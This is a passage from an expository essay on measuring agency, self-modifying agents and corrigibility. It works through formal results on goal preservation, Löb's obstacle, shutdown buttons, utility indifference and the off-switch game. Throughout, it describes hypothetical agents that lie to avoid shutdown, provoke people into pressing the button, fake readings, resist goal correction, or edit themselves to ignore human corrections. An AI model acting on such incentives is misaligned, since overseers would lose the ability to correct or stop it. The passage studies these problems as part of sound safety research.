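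No mouse can exceed these figures in its room. But each of these two mice scores zero on the other measure, so in the middle room their totals are 0.19 and 0.81 bits, both below the limit of 1. The paper suggests that some trade-off is always present, which is too strong. According to Hadi, Abel said more carefully at the seminar that an agent that scores low on both measures can raise one without lowering the other, and that the trade-off appears only near the limit.

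The downside of control is clearer if the bias of the room's coin slowly changes. A mouse that always stays in the last room can never detect the change, because the coin no longer affects anything it sees.

Abel also presented two small experiments with an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options with different chances of reward. Making the agent's choices more random lowered its plasticity, which reached zero when every choice was random. Making it more optimistic about options it had not tried raised its empowerment, because a pessimistic agent stayed with one option. Gopnik found the first result counterintuitive, since exploration is supposed to help an agent learn. Abel answered that useful exploration has two stages. The agent must first cause varied outcomes, which requires empowerment, and then change its behavior in response, which requires plasticity. An agent that acts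 entirely at random never reaches the second stage.

### What the numbers leave out

These measures cover only behaviour. An agent may change its internal settings without affecting its actions for a long time, and its measured plasticity will not reflect the change during that time. For example, the learner described earlier edited its own update rule until it gave almost no weight to corrections from people. If nobody corrects it during the measurement window, its score will be the same as before the edit. Conversely, a thermostat has plasticity even though its policy never changes, because its readings determine when the heater is on.

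Abel and colleagues note that the same mathematics would work with the agent's policy or internal state in place of its actions. If the measure used policy, a thermostat would score zero, while Ashby's homeostat would score above zero, because what happened to its magnets determined when it changed its wiring. An experimenter would need access to the agent's internals to use this version. Work on trained networks that lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning, is closer to this version than to the one based on actions.

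Under this measure, every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment. Suppose a mouse explores a fixed maze and turns back whenever it meets a wall. The mouse responds to what it sees, but the maze and the mouse's earlier moves already determine every observation, so the observations add nothing for someone who knows those moves. If an experimenter draws the maze at random from several, the same mouse behaving in the same way has positive plasticity. The measure depends on uncertainty in the environment, whereas the mouse needs to look around because it doesn't know the maze. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the result is puzzling and suggest that a version based on the agent's limited memory or beliefs would avoid it.

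The mirror result implies that a deterministic agent has zero actual empowerment. An ordinary thermostat is deterministic, so it scores zero even while it is heating the room, because anyone who knows its past readings can work out when the heater was on. If its relay sometimes sticks at random, the score becomes positive. Potential empowerment avoids this problem by measuring what the best controller could do with the same heater, but that describes the heater more than the thermostat.

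Neither measure shows whether the influence serves a goal. If the heater has failed, so that only the weather affects the room, a thermostat that signals for heat when the room is cold has exactly the same plasticity as one wired in reverse to signal for heat when the room is warm. Lowering the setting from 20 °C to 15 °C can leave both scores unchanged. Abel considered treating reward as a special part of the observation and measuring how sensitive the agent is to it, but told the seminar that this would not capture whether the agent's influence and adaptation serve a goal.

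### Changing what the actions do

A causal test comes closer to measuring goal-directedness. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any plug chosen for the purpose, but it is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

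Their main example is another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will start going left. The mouse should also switch if the ice changes instead, so that it usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

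Further interventions can identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The experimenter also checks that the mouse stops adapting when its choice no longer affects anything. If it kept adapting, something other than the consequences of its choice might be causing the change in behaviour. Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into an algorithm that identifies which variables in a system are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

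The thermostat shows how the two approaches can disagree. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero. A thermostat with a slightly unreliable relay, in a room with changeable weather, meets that condition. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat turns on the cooler whenever the room is too cold, making it colder. The thermostat and the room still influence each other, but the thermostat's policy does not change, so it is not an agent on Kenton and colleagues' definition. The homeostat does better on this kind of test, because it rewired itself after the operator reversed one of its connections.

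Kenton and colleagues add that whether something counts as an agent depends on where the observer draws its boundary. Designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. By the same reasoning, they consider reinforcement learning's training process an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes. Language models are harder to classify, since a model with fixed weights may still choose differently when told that a tool now works in another way.

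For questions about goals, the causal test is more useful than the two scores, but it requires more of the experimenter, who must be able to change how the world responds and let the system learn of the change. In principle, an experimenter could run the test before and after a system modifies itself. If the mouse followed the cheese before the change and follows the warmest square afterwards, its goal has changed, even if its empowerment and plasticity have not. The proof that the algorithm makes no mistakes also assumes that agents choose optimally in every situation the experimenter creates. An agent that recognised the test and behaved differently during it would break this assumption, and the algorithm might then attribute the wrong goal to it.

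## When an agent would keep its own goal

An agent that can predict the effects of its actions can also predict and evaluate what would happen if it changed its own goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost every such agent would leave its goal unchanged. The agent can only judge a new goal by its present one, and if it came to pursue something else, it would usually serve the present goal badly.

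### Omohundro's argument

In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Steve Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gives it the goal of burning books, it will later destroy the books it now wants to keep. An agent that foresees this has a reason to refuse. It doesn't need to care about its own identity, because keeping the goal is just a means to having more books.

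A change an agent makes to itself affects everything it does afterwards. The benefit of a faster algorithm and the damage from a subtle mistake in the goal both recur at every later step. Omohundro therefore expected these agents to study themselves closely before editing anything. He also expected them to write out their goals as explicit utility functions, because later versions will make their own edits and need a clear statement of what those edits should achieve.

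Omohundro allowed three exceptions, all arising because a utility function is physically stored somewhere. An agent might have a goal about the stored function itself, such as keeping its value at zero for as long as possible. It might delete parts of a very large utility function that it never expects to use. Or it might add a desire for revenge and show the new function to its rivals so that they leave it alone. Omohundro called these cases odd, but the last seems less odd than the others, since it could arise whenever others can inspect an agent's code.

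The argument also assumes that the agent has one consistent goal to protect. Omohundro supported this assumption by pointing out that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever. He argued that a self-improving agent would find and remove such flaws before anyone exploited them. But an agent with inconsistent preferences has no single utility function to preserve, so becoming consistent changes its goal. The traveller would have to give up at least one of her three preferences, and the argument doesn't determine which.

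### Three ways to score a self-change

Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and found that it holds only for agents that calculate value in a particular way. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function or policy that the agent will use at the next step. An agent that selects its current one again does not modify itself. The agent gets between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step and multiplies utility that is k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Its expected total discounted utility is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

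Ordinary learning is not self-modification in this model. A Q-learning agent, for example, changes its choice in a given situation as it gains experience, but its policy, the single rule that determines its next action from its whole history, stays the same.

Let u be the agent's present utility function and π its present policy. Let u′ and π′ be the ones it will have after the action it is considering. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how they value that action:

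- hedonistic: the expected value of u′ + γV(π)
- ignorant: the expected value of u + γV(π)
- realistic: the expected value of u + γV(π′)

V is the value of all later steps, calculated the same way. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An *ignorant* agent scores future steps with its present utility function, but assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions even after it replaces that policy. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but expects the new policy to choose its actions.

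The chess agent described earlier shows the difference. It can type a command that makes its utility function always return 1. Suppose it plays one game per step, gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and has a discount factor of 0.9. It wins 60 per cent of its games, the best possible rate against its opponents. After the rewrite, every move would seem equally good to it, and it would win only 10 per cent. If it keeps its goal, all three formulas give 0.6 × 10 = 6.

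| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it to "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 at every step after the rewrite, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. The ignorant agent expects to keep winning 60 per cent of its games whether or not it makes the rewrite, so it is indifferent. The realistic agent expects to play the current game with its present policy and all later games with the new one. It therefore values the rewrite at 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.5 and declines it.

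### What the theorems establish

Everitt and colleagues prove that rewriting the goal to "always 1" is optimal for hedonistic agents in every situation, because no policy can score more than 1/(1 − γ) and this one scores exactly that. They associate the fault with agents that optimise whatever utility they receive at each step, as in reinforcement learning. At worst, the rewritten agent would act only to survive and keep receiving its false scores, and might be hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being switched off, and the paper leaves open which would happen.

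The theorem shows that self-modification makes no difference to the value an ignorant agent calculates. The agent therefore has no reason to seek or avoid changing itself, and may damage itself by accident. For example, a Mars rover changes its own policy if it drives into a rock and breaks its computer. Designers who treat an agent as separate from its world will typically build an ignorant one. More knowledge may not help, since an agent can model its self-changes accurately and still calculate value with a formula that leaves them out.

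The result for realistic agents supports Omohundro. If the first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, then every later policy chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Suppose a possible successor would act worse than the agent's present policy after some observation. The agent gives every observation at least a small probability, so this successor has a lower expected value than the present policy, and an optimal agent will not choose it. The same reasoning applies at the next step.

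Everitt and colleagues admit that realistic agents perform well almost by definition, since the formula for value uses the agent's original utility function and accounts for the effects of self-modification. But their theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent chooses between equally good actions. Bill Hibbard's 2012 result was weaker, proving only that at least one optimal policy avoids self-modification. Ignorant agents also have such a policy, yet they can still ruin themselves.

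The theorem protects the agent's performance but does not guarantee that its goal stays the same. In the chess example, a successor that wins a share w of its games is worth 0.6 + 9w, whatever its goal is. A realistic agent could accept a successor with a different utility function if the successor's moves were just as good. The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. The successor might act badly if a fault or an outsider put it in a position that it would never have entered by itself.

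A realistic agent may also resist its designers when they try to correct a badly specified goal. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what people want, it may modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop exploring. Suppose the designers of a game-playing agent make it try an unfamiliar opening in 5 per cent of its games. If it expects to lose these games more often, it has a reason to delete the instruction, even though exploring might have shown that its expectation was wrong. Adaptive controllers need test signals for much the same reason, but they cannot delete them.

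### The assumptions behind goal preservation

The theorem assumes that the agent already makes the best possible choices, so no successor can do better. In practice, agents modify themselves to improve. If a faster search would raise the chess agent's wins from 60 to 70 per cent, the upgrade would be worth 0.6 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.9, and the agent would accept it.

Suppose the upgrade has a chance p of corrupting the goal and reducing wins to 10 per cent. The upgrade is then worth 6.9 − 5.4p, which is more than 6 when p is below one in six. So an agent that reasons as Omohundro described, with accurate beliefs, will risk its goal to gain skill. If it took ten upgrades that were each worth a 10 per cent risk to its goal, the chance that the goal survived them all would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

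The theorem also assumes that the agent correctly predicts the effects of modifying itself. In the model, the agent chooses a new policy and gets exactly that policy. If the chess agent wrongly believed that "always 1" would leave its play unchanged, it would be as indifferent to the rewrite as an ignorant agent. If it mistook the rewrite for the faster search, it would value the rewrite at 6.9 and install it. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

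Finally, the agent's beliefs about what it will observe next must not depend on changes to its utility function or policy, except through its later actions. This condition fails if others can read its code. Suppose a rival demands half of the chess agent's computing power and threatens to wreck both machines if it refuses. Giving in would reduce the agent's wins to 40 per cent, for a total value of about 4, while being wrecked would give it 0. The agent would therefore give in, and the rival knows this. If the agent first adds a strong preference for refusing whatever the consequences, and the rival can see the change, the rival has no reason to make the threat. The agent then keeps its total value of 6, so changing its utility function was the right choice by its original goal. The risk is that some rival makes the threat anyway and the agent lets itself be wrecked.

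### Small mistakes and a long future

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops the assumption of perfect optimisation. It defines an ε-optimiser as an agent whose choices are worth at most ε less than the best available. For the chess agent, ε = 0.1 seems a small error when the total value is 6.

But this agent could install a successor that plays perfectly for 39 games and then loses every game. From game 40 onwards the loss is 6, but at the start it counts for only 0.9³⁹ × 6, or about 0.099. The choice is therefore within the permitted error. In general, Tětek and colleagues prove that the expected loss at step t can be as large as

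min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)),

and that some agents come close to this limit. The first term grows exponentially with time. The proof reverses the arithmetic of the example. A loss of δ at step t counts for γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, and this must not exceed ε. By contrast, an agent that makes errors of the same size but cannot modify itself stays within ε throughout, because the same decision procedure is still in use at game 40.

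An agent that discounts the future more heavily could start losing sooner. With an error of the same relative size, one sixtieth of the total value, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 could start losing every game as early as game 7, compared with game 409 for an agent with a factor of 0.99.

A successor can also stay within the permitted error while failing badly after a rare event. In a case adapted from the paper, a successor plays perfectly unless it sees one unusual opening in the first game, in which case it loses every later game. If the opening has a 1 per cent chance of appearing, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.9 × 6 = 0.054, which is again within the permitted error.

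These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this much. They also point out that the distant losses matter little if the discounting reflects what people care about. The losses do matter if the designers discounted the future only because planning for it was too hard to compute. Computational difficulty seems the more likely reason in practice, and an agent built this way has little incentive to check how its successors will behave in the distant future.

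Self-modification does not, however, increase the loss caused by a mistaken utility function. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, its total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), because it may overrate a bad option by ε and underrate a good one by ε. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.2 out of a possible 10. The bound does not grow with time, since each successor inherits the same slightly wrong goal and pursues it just as exactly. Tětek and colleagues found the same for mistaken beliefs about the environment and for too strong a preference for early rewards.

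A constant loss can still be large. If the agent's probabilities for what it will observe are wrong by at most 0.01, the bound is about 1.65 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.99, it is 99.5 out of a possible 100, and the actual worst case is at least half of that. The result for utility functions also requires the error to be small in every situation. If designers specify a goal that is right in almost every situation but badly wrong in one that the agent can bring about, the agent will preserve that mistake unchanged.

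An agent that mispredicts the effect of an edit to itself makes a poor choice by its own standards, so this error counts as imperfect optimisation, where the losses can grow. It isn't a mistaken belief in the sense used here, because the model still assumes that the agent gets exactly the successor it chooses.

### Rewriting only after a proof

An agent might avoid such mistakes by changing itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003) described such a design in *Gödel Machines*. The design is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves.

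A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with its environment and can be any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, the costs and rewards, whatever the designers know about the environment, and its own initial code. The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites of the machine's code along with attempted proofs. It can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so every theorem it proves follows from the axioms. When it proves that making a particular rewrite now would give more utility than leaving the code alone, the machine makes that rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

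Schmidhuber proved that each such rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. If the machine leaves its code alone, the search continues and may find something better, so to justify a rewrite it has to prove that rewriting now is worth more than waiting. It cannot take a small improvement that provably blocks a larger one later. But if the axioms are wrong about the environment, a valid proof can support a harmful rewrite.

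The Gödel machine resembles a realistic agent that requires a proof where others would accept an estimate. It therefore cannot make any improvement that it cannot prove useful, and in some environments it may never find such a proof. Schmidhuber replied that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, humans cannot do much either. This is unconvincing, because engineers often adopt improvements based on tests, without anything close to a proof. The machine's axioms can include probabilities, so it could prove that a risky upgrade is worthwhile on average, but someone would first have to supply axioms from which the size of the risk follows.

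### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

A rewrite is harder to justify when the new version will go on proving things and acting on them. The old version can't foresee every proof the new one will find, and if it could, it would have little to gain from building the new one. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) discuss the Vingean principle, the requirement that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. For example, a programmer can be sure that her chess program will beat her, even though she can't predict its moves, because of what she knows about how it works.

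In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building other agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals. The pattern repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. They found that Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, obstructs the most straightforward way to formalise this.

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and wants to build a successor with the same rule and the same axioms. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the agent must accept that whatever the successor proves is true. This means accepting "if S is provable, then S is true", written □S → S, even for statements it has not yet proved. By Löb's theorem, if a system of this kind proves □S → S, it also proves S. An agent that accepted □S → S for every statement could therefore prove every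 statement, including "2 + 2 = 5" and "all actions are safe".

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if L is provable, then S". Assume that the system has already proved □S → S.

1. Suppose L is provable. Then the system can prove what L states, namely that if L is provable, S follows.
2. It can also prove that L is provable, because it can check its own proofs. Putting the two together, it can prove S.
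3. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if L is provable, then S is provable (□L → □S).
4. It has already proved □S → S, so it now has □L → S. But this is exactly what L states, so the system has proved L.
5. Since L is provable, and □L → S, the system proves S.

An agent can avoid the problem by giving its successor weaker axioms, since a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the successor then has to weaken its own successor in the same way, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

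*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle affects not only formal proof but also the standard logics of knowledge and belief used in philosophy, computer science and game theory. Under their usual rules, agents believe what follows from their beliefs, know what they believe, and believe every theorem of the logic. If agents can also form sentences about their own beliefs, these rules are enough to derive Löb's theorem. Logics of knowledge add the rule that whatever an agent knows is true (□S → S for every S), which makes them inconsistent. Even the weaker assumption that an agent never believes a contradiction makes these logics inconsistent. The paper proposes two alternative logics that avoid this inconsistency.

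Many self-changes don't require this kind of trust. An agent that adds memory or installs a faster chess search can check the new part by its existing standards of proof. The obstacle appears when it has to prove that those standards are sound. People learn new habits of thought without proving that their own reasoning is sound, so the theorem does not show that self-improvement is impossible. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the obstacle limits self-improvement without ruling it out, and turns to approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Checking individual changes has a separate limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no checking program that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject every other change.

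### Trust without certainty

An agent that maximises expected utility does not need to be certain about its successor. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not show that such agents would trust their successors, so Demski and colleagues looked for conditions under which they would.

Their agents use updateless decision theory, so they follow the policy they would have committed to before learning which situation they were in. For example, suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An ordinary agent that sees heads will refuse, since paying can now only cost it money. But before the toss, a policy of paying after heads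 is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average. The ordinary agent therefore has a reason to rewrite its policy before the toss, even though its goal of making money stays the same. An updateless agent already follows the paying policy, so it doesn't need to rewrite anything.

A version of the agent that chooses its complete policy at the start never strictly prefers to modify itself if only its outward behaviour affects how well it does. For any policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. The condition on behaviour fails when a rival can read the agent's code, as in the blackmail example. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation, which leaves no later self for it to trust.

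A more realistic version chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red the other time, pressing red has the higher expected payoff. An agent in this situation would rather become one that plans both choices together.

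Demski and colleagues prove that the one-at-a-time version has no reason to modify itself if there are no such traps and several other assumptions hold. It must know that its later self will follow the same decision rule, but it does not need to know what that self will do, so the result is consistent with the Vingean principle. It must also know, or overestimate, how valuable its later choice will be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The proof also assumes that each self-modification can change only one later decision and cannot force further modifications.

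They present these results as preliminary sketches. They expect to weaken the restriction on self-modification, but think some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good. This is because, at any finite time, some of the change's consequences are still to come.

Another gap is that the theorems require agents to reason accurately about their own calculations. Demski and colleagues hope to use logical induction, a method published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It revises the probabilities over time so that no simple betting strategy can exploit them indefinitely. An agent could use it to form beliefs about what its own code will do. But the early probabilities can be almost anything, and an updateless agent that relied on them might commit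 itself to a bad plan. Demski and colleagues suggest several conditions that might fix this, but so far these are conjectures.

Self-modifying systems built on language models generally rely on testing instead. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which a system identifies a weakness, then proposes, evaluates and applies a change. The most ambitious systems also apply this cycle to the procedure that makes the changes. Pu and colleagues warn that the reported gains may reflect flawed evaluations. In Tětek and colleagues' terms, these systems are imperfect optimisers. A test suite that covers only the first 39 games would not detect a successor that starts losing at game 40.

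## Goals that accept correction

An agent that reliably keeps its goal will also keep a wrong one. If an installer sets a heating agent to 35 °C by mistake and returns to change it to 20 °C, the agent has a reason to lock the dial or show a false reading, because a 20 °C room scores badly under its current goal.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it despite having an incentive to resist. It should at least tolerate people who try to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help them. It should not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair or report broken safety measures, and any new agent it builds should be corrigible too.

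They studied a small version of the problem, in which the only correction is a shutdown button. A satisfactory agent would meet five requirements:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds subagents and successors only if they also obey the button.
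5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A shutdown button works on simple software because the software can't interfere with it. The difficulty starts with agents that can consider disabling the button, persuading people not to press it, or building a successor without one.

### Paying an agent to shut down

The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose that running normally is worth 10 points and that there is an even chance that people will press the button. By giving up 1 point of normal utility, the agent can either tell a lie that lowers this chance to 10 per cent or provoke people in a way that raises it to 90 per cent.

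| Reward for shutting down | Value of honest behaviour | Value of lying | Value of provoking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | Lies |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Stays honest |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 | Provokes |

With no reward, for example, lying is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Soares and colleagues prove that a low enough reward always makes such a lie worthwhile, and a high enough one makes provocation worthwhile. Provocation may be more dangerous, since an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make people press it.

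A shutdown reward of 10 works here because it equals the value of normal running, but that value changes. If the agent wins a lottery and normal running becomes worth 30, the agent again has a reason to avoid shutdown. A setback that lowers the value below 10 gives it a reason to seek shutdown.

Penalizing an agent for deception does not remove its incentive to influence its programmers, so it would look for ways to influence them that their definition of deception had missed. Soares and colleagues compare adding such penalties to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster to stop it from burning bread.

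### Making the agent indifferent

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined people using explosives and a detonator to guard an AI. The AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person holding it. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the threat, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

Soares and colleagues turned this into a correction that adjusts itself. Let U_N be the normal utility function and U_S the one that rewards shutting down. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action a, the agent receives U_S plus

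f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without the press. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Both outcomes are then worth E[U_N | not pressed; a], so the agent gains nothing by changing the chance of a press. In the example, honest behaviour is worth 10 and lying 9, whatever people do with the button. After a lottery win, the compensation rises as well. The agent still shuts down when someone presses the button, because its choices after the press cannot affect f.

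According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the agent should also want to keep the switch working when it can modify itself. The correction above doesn't achieve this. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the switch would take a little extra computing time. If the agent leaves this feature out, a shutdown goes badly and U_S falls, but f rises by the same amount. The agent therefore won't give up anything, however small, to make the machines stoppable. The same applies when it rewrites its own code.

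The agent also has an incentive that Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. It behaves as if committing to press the button after bad news could prevent that news. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to destructive acts after every bad outcome.

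Soares and colleagues thought that treating hypothetical events differently might solve the coin-toss problem. They found the agent's failure to protect its shutdown behaviour harder to fix, because the compensation itself causes it. Someone also has to write U_S. An agent that is halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping every crane at once, but dismantling the site safely might take days.

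### Deferring because the human knows something

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the agent a reason to value its off switch. Their robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

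Let U be the action's value to the person, with 0 for switching off, and let p(U) be the probability that she allows an action of that value. The gain from deferring, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

Δ = E[p(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

An informed and rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The first term then includes only the cases where U is positive, so Δ cannot be negative. Δ is strictly positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

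Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting alone is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the person stops the action in the bad case, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Now suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting alone is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9, a gain of only 0.5. That gain disappears if the person chooses wrongly more than about one time in nineteen. If she errs one time in ten, deferring is worth about 8.05, and the robot does better by acting alone. With the first set of numbers, deferring is still worth 4.6 at the same one-in-ten error rate.

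A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the robot relies on its own estimate of how reliable people are when it decides whether to defer. As it observes people and becomes surer of what they want, the benefit of deferring shrinks towards zero, while people go on making mistakes. It could therefore defer at first and later stop, even though its goal has not changed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when a person who is not fully rational communicates her preferences to a robot, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

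Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that knowing someone's preferences is different from knowing the facts. A robot might have exact information about how much a driver values safety and still not detect a child standing behind the car. If the driver can see the child, her decision to stop the robot still gives it information it lacked. They advise designers to make the robot as uncertain as the evidence warrants, but no more. As *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes, a robot that is too uncertain defers readily but is too inefficient to be useful.

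This answers the worry about learning only if the robot learns in the right way. Soares and colleagues had already objected that programmers can make mistakes in the rule an agent uses to work out what people want. Suppose they tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to stop any alarming behaviour by saying that they are dissatisfied. The agent might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would try to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it is certain about the rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot that can learn from sources other than the person might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

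### An outer goal that contains the switch

Soares and colleagues analysed an agent with a utility function that nothing in the world could alter. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) places the reward function inside the world and has the agent predict what will happen if that function changes. The agent's outer reward function contains two inner ones and a rule for switching between them when people press a button. Since the switching rule is part of the outer function, the agent's usual incentive to preserve its goal helps to protect the rule.

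Holtman's simulated agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. At each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. An electric car is always worth 1, while a petrol car is worth 2 until people press the button and −2 afterwards. They press it after step 6 unless the agent gives up one car per step to lobby them for delay. Without a correction, the agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect. Once each round of lobbying could postpone the press by 1.5 steps or more, people never pressed the button during the 25 steps.

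The correction is a one-time reward, given at the moment of the press, equal to the value of continuing under the old inner goal minus the value of following the new one. Suppose, for simplicity, that the factory never closes and the discount factor is 0.9. Petrol cars bring 20 points a step, for a total of 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200, and electric cars bring a total of 100. The correction is then 200 − 100 = 100. After a press, the agent gets 100 from the correction and 100 from electric cars, the same 200 it would have had without a press. In the simulations, the corrected agent did not lobby.

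Suppose the agent considers editing the second inner goal so that a petrol car is worth +1.5 after the press. Its later self would then keep building petrol cars. The agent's present reward function assigns these −20 a step, or −200 in total. The payment is still 100, so the edit leads to −100 instead of 200, and the agent rejects it. Holtman proves that the incentive to reject such an edit exists whenever there is some chance of a press.

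The compensating reward does not protect the equipment that the second goal needs. In one simulation, a process was going to disable electric production, and the agent would not give up a single petrol car to prevent it, because the reward would have risen to match the expected loss after the button press. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 points for any state in which the agent could not reach a minimum score on the second goal. With this penalty, the agent protected the equipment and avoided building a second petrol line that nobody could stop. But the penalty would give it no reason to make an engine-building subagent stoppable, because the second goal counts only finished cars. Holtman expects capable agents to seek control over their subagents anyway, which is plausible but unproved.

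The proof assumes that the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function untouched. Holtman tested what happens when this assumption fails by having an outsider offer the agent free petrol cars if it deleted the payment rule. The agent refused four cars but accepted six. A penalty of 10,000 points for changing its reward function raised the number of cars needed to persuade it to 5,006. But an agent with such a penalty would also hand over cars to anyone who made even a weak threat to alter its reward function.

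This design has drawbacks even when nobody attacks it. The agent plans as if the button will never be pressed, so it will upgrade its petrol line just before a press and never use the upgrade. It is also indifferent to pressing or disabling the button unless doing so sets back its goal, so designers have to make sure that interference does. The people who press the button can only switch the agent to the second goal that the designers wrote in advance, although Holtman's later work covers open-ended updates.

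### Removing the gain from avoiding updates

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, converts an existing goal into one that accepts updates, without specifying the new goal in advance. In the main example, an agent walks to a target across a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A detour leads to a button that disables such requests. The conversion has four steps:

1. Give the agent a free option to refuse updates. A costly detour to the button is then pointless, since refusing has the same effect.
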